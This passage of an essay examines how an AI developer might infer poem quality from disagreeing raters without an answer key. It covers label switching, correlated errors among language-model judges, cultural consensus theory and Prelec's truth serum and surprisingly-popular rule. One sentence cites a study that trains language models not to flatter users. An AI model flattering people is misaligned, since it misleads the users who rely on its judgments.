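A narrow majority becomes a certainty in two rounds, partly because the minority's votes end up counting for the majority. In round 1, the four approvals alone would give A a 76% chance of being good. The three rejections raise it to 88%, because raters 5 to 7 are now estimated to be more likely to reject a good poem than a bad one. By the end, they are estimated to be always wrong, so a rejection from one of them is as strong evidence that a poem is good as an approval from rater 1.

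Treating a rater's dislike of a poem as evidence that the poem is good makes sense if she has mixed up the two buttons, but much less sense if she has different taste.

If the developer starts from the minority's choices instead, the calculation ends with D, E and F as the good poems and raters 5 to 7 as the perfect judges. Both answers fit the verdicts equally well. In each, half of the poems are good and every rater behaves exactly as her rates predict, so the probability of the observed verdicts is (1/2)^6, or 1 in 64. As with the six critics, the developer can't tell from the approvals which camp is right.

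Statisticians call this label switching, and they usually deal with it by trusting the majority. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) starts its calculation from the assumption that most annotators label consistently. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to language models acting as judges, chooses whichever labelling agrees better with the majority vote. Trusting the majority is reasonable for medical records, since most doctors diagnose better than chance, but less so for taste, because Hume thinks true judges are rare. In his example, Sancho's kinsmen were right about the wine even though they were outnumbered.

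The method is more useful when raters disagree less neatly. If most raters have some skill and a few click at random, the random clickers' two rates will be about equal, so their votes will have almost no effect on the result.

### Shared mistakes

The calculation multiplies the raters' rates, which is valid only if they make their mistakes independently. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this independence the model's key assumption. For example, if a poem is bad and Ida wrongly approves it, that must not make Leo more likely to approve it.

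Suppose that half of all poems are good and four raters each judge 70% of poems correctly. If all four approve a poem and their errors are independent, the chance that it is good is about 97%. If three of them copy the fourth, the chance is still 70%. Raters can make the same mistakes without copying one another, because they may have had the same teacher or the poem may be difficult. Many readers will miss the irony in a quietly ironic poem, for example. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out that the Dawid–Skene model does not account for difficulty.

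*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the problem in language models, on a labelling task that had nothing to do with literature. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

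effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Human raters may do better than this, but their judgments of literary quality are unlikely to be independent if nearly all of them learned to write in the same kind of workshop. The method would then count judgments they learned there as if each rater had reached them on their own. A developer could reduce the problem by hiring people with very different educations, though she would first have to find out how each person was educated.

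*The Metanym Game* (2026), a benchmark in which language models rate one another's work without an answer key, limits the method for this reason. It measures a model's competence about facts by how closely its ratings follow those of the other competent models. It doesn't measure taste this way, on the grounds that agreement on taste is shared convention and giving more weight to those who agree would "launder conformity into competence". That view of taste may be too sweeping, since Hume would say that people also agree about Homer because of how human minds work. But we can't tell from the verdicts alone which explanation is right.

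### Is there one answer to know?

Anthropologists have the developer's problem when they ask people in an unfamiliar culture about local customs without knowing the right answers or who knows them. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed a solution now called cultural consensus theory. They reasoned that tennis players will agree with one another about tennis more than other people do, so someone who knows nothing about the game can identify the players by seeing whose answers agree most.

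The theory makes three assumptions. One set of correct answers applies to everybody, people answer independently, and each person's competence is the same for every question. Competence, D, is the chance that someone knows the answer and doesn't have to guess. On true-or-false questions, two people will give the same answer if they both know it, and will match half the time otherwise:

chance of a match = D₁ × D₂ + (1 − D₁ × D₂) ÷ 2

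Doubling the observed share of matches and subtracting one therefore gives D₁ × D₂. Suppose three people answer a long questionnaire. The first and second match on 86% of the questions, the first and third on 77%, and the second and third on 74%. The three products are then 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48, and the first person's competence is

D₁ = √(0.72 × 0.54 ÷ 0.48) = 0.9

The second person's is 0.8 and the third's is 0.6. The anthropologist gets these values without knowing any of the correct answers. To find the answers, the anthropologist gives each person a weight of ln((1 + D) ÷ (1 − D)), or about 2.9, 2.2 and 1.4. The best-informed person outweighs either of the others, but not both together.

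Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. The competence scores correlated at 0.93 with scores from the real answer key, and the method got 39 of the 40 answers right. It got one question wrong, whether the star of *Spartacus* had the surname Burton, because most of the students wrongly thought he did. With only four students, two good and two bad, it still got 37 right.

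Before scoring anyone's competence, the researchers check that there is a single set of answers to measure it against. If there is, one factor should explain most of the pattern of matches, several times as much as the next factor does, and everyone should have a positive value on it.

Romney and colleagues illustrate the check with Weller's interviews about 27 diseases in a Guatemalan town. When 24 people said which diseases were contagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second only 8%. When 23 people said which diseases needed hot or cold medicines, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative values on the first. They then analysed the other 12 people separately, in case those 12 shared a culture, but the answers failed the check again. They concluded that these people had no shared beliefs about hot and cold medicines, so scoring anyone's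 competence would have been meaningless.

The seven raters show why the check requires positive values. Raters in opposite camps never match, so the product of their competences is −1. One of the two must therefore have negative competence, which the theory doesn't allow. Yet a single factor explains their verdicts perfectly, with the first four raters at one end and the other three at the other. Someone who looked only at how much the first factor explained would conclude that all seven shared one culture.

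Two recent uses of the theory need care. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) counts a group as one culture if its first factor is more than three times as large as its second. It had language models play four people from each of 20 countries, and in its tests with two models every group easily exceeded that threshold. But the same model played all four people in a group, so their agreement could have come from the model as easily as from a shared culture. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), which compares language models with survey respondents, computes competence from the absolute value of a person's position on the first factor. A developer who applied that formula to the seven raters without first checking for negative values would rate all seven as fully competent.

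### Is literary quality like contagion?

Hume could say that Milton's superiority to Ogilby is like the contagion of measles, on which everyone in the town agreed, and that the choice between Ovid and Horace is more like the question of hot and cold medicines, on which they didn't agree. The check would then show which disputes have a standard. Romney and colleagues are more cautious about this use of the theory. They write that a coherent culture can't consist of idiosyncratic views, and that "preference" data need other kinds of model.

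Their results also suggest a rough test for readers. The average correlation between two people's answers was 0.69 for contagion and 0.13 for hot and cold medicines, and they think the assumptions probably fail if this average falls much below 0.3. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, the creative-writing experts' kappas for writing quality were all above 0.3, and the lay judges' were all below it. Kappa is close to a correlation when raters use the two answers about equally often. So the experts may well have shared a set of answers, while the lay judges look more like the Guatemalans when asked about medicines.

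The experts' answers might still be wrong. An anthropologist who wants to know what a town believes about contagion can learn it from what the townspeople agree on, whether or not the belief is true. The theory likewise suits a developer who wants to know what MFA graduates admire, but she needs a further reason to trust the graduates if she wants to know what is good.

Agreement also varies within a single work. *TangPoetryBench* (2026) collected 1,527 ratings of AI-made illustrations of Chinese poems. On images that several people rated, agreement was highest for the more objective qualities and lowest for overall and emotional judgments. Similarly, the professionals in the *Human Creativity Benchmark* agreed more about how well work followed the prompt than about how it looked. *TangPoetryBench* gives each image one true label for whether any writing in it is intact, because that is nearly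 a matter of fact. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) similarly recommends that scholars of culture use Dawid and Skene's approach when they assume a shared underlying category.

*Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures* (2025) compared 4,835 people in ten countries and found that they consistently preferred symmetrical shapes but differed most over melodies. Taste in poetry is probably more like taste in melodies, because readers need to know a language and some of its literature before they can respond to a poem.

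A developer who finds no single consensus can look for several. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) extends the theory by estimating a separate set of answers for each culture, and it predicts those answers from the content of the questions. For the seven raters, such a model could find two cultures, each with its own answers about which poems are good. This resembles Windsor's proposal of separate aesthetic worlds. It describes the raters more fairly than calling three of them perfectly wrong, but the developer would still have to decide which culture to hire from.

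### Rewarding honest answers

Asking raters what they think other people will answer gives the developer information that isn't in their votes. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, uses such predictions to reward honesty where nobody can check the truth. Each rater gives her own answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The main part of her score is

log (share of people who gave her answer ÷ average share that people predicted for it)

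where the average is a geometric one. A second part rewards her for accurate predictions. She therefore does well if her answer is more common than people expected, even if few people gave it.

Suppose a rater likes a strange poem. Before reading it, she and everyone else thought it equally likely that 40% or 10% of readers would like it. Because she likes it, she now thinks the higher figure is 80% likely, so she expects 34% of readers to agree with her. By the same reasoning, someone who dislikes the poem expects only 22% of readers to like it. The first rater knows she is probably in a minority, but she has reason to think people will underestimate its size. If everyone else is honest, her expected score is about 0.17 for saying that she likes the poem and −0.12 for saying that she doesn't.

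This would help a developer who suspects that her raters say whatever they think the company wants. But it doesn't find good judges, because Anna, who dislikes the taste of leather in wine, Ben, who enjoys it, and an admirer of Ogilby can all do best by being honest.

Honest answers lose their advantage under Prelec's score in some conditions. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the score to train language models not to flatter people, mentions two that Prelec identified: people already know how common each answer is, or they give the same answer for different reasons. Both are likely with literature. Readers already know that Homer is admired, and one may like a poem for its clarity while another likes it for its strangeness. In both cases, a reader learns little about other readers from her own reaction.

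A rater also has to have an opinion before she can report it honestly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often don't have one and make up an answer from cues in the question. In data on harmful content, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Like Weiss and Shanteau's index, this filter needs no gold judgments, but it is clearly not neutral, and the reversals alone don't show whether the new verdicts are better.

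### When the minority wins

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use predictions to find the right answer as well as to encourage honesty. They choose the answer that is more popular than people predict, and suggest panel decisions about artistic merit as one use of this method.

In their best-known example, people had to say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is much more famous. RetailWire reports the results for a group of MIT students:

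| Answer | Share who gave it | Average share predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | about 67% | 77% | −10 points |
| No | about 33% | 23% | +10 points |

The rule selects "no" even though most students answered "yes". Students who thought Philadelphia was the capital expected nearly everyone to agree with them. As Princeton Engineering explains, those who knew better also expected most people to say "yes", because they could see why someone would make the mistake. Both groups therefore predicted fewer "no" votes than there were.

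MIT News reports that the surprisingly popular rule made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, extended the rule from single answers to rankings. In an online experiment, they found that even a few predictions helped it do better than ordinary voting methods. Prelec's group applies his truth serum to artistic judgments, according to the MIT Neuroeconomics Laboratory's *Bayesian Truth Serum*.

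Predictions could break the tie between the two solutions for the seven raters. Three of the seven, or 43%, reject poem A. If raters 1 to 4 each expected 10% to reject it and raters 5 to 7 each expected 50%, the average prediction would be 27%. Rejection would then be surprisingly popular, because it was more common than predicted, and the minority's verdict would win.

The rule works if the people who are right understand the popular mistake, while those who make it don't suspect that anyone disagrees. This is plausible for some literary questions. A reader who notices that a love poem is a parody can usually see how others might take it seriously, but readers who take it seriously may never have considered that it was a parody.

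It is less plausible for a verdict on quality, because an unusual taste can produce the same numbers as special knowledge. Suppose 10 readers in 100 prefer Ogilby to Milton, and each correctly predicts that 10% of readers will. The other 90 can hardly imagine such a preference, and each predicts 2%. The average prediction is 2.8%, below the actual 10%, so the preference for Ogilby is surprisingly popular and the rule ranks him above Milton.

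To get more detailed predictions, a developer could give MFA graduates and lay readers pairs of stories and ask each group which story the other would prefer and why. Graduates who have outgrown a taste for florid prose may predict the lay readers' reasons well, while the lay readers may be unable to say what bothers the graduates. That would be some evidence that the graduates notice more, and it resembles Mill's appeal to people who have experienced both of the pleasures being compared. But popular taste is easier to learn about than a workshop's taste, because best-sellers are easy to find. The developer should therefore first teach each group about the other's favourites for the same length of time, though even then the group that predicts better may not judge stories better.
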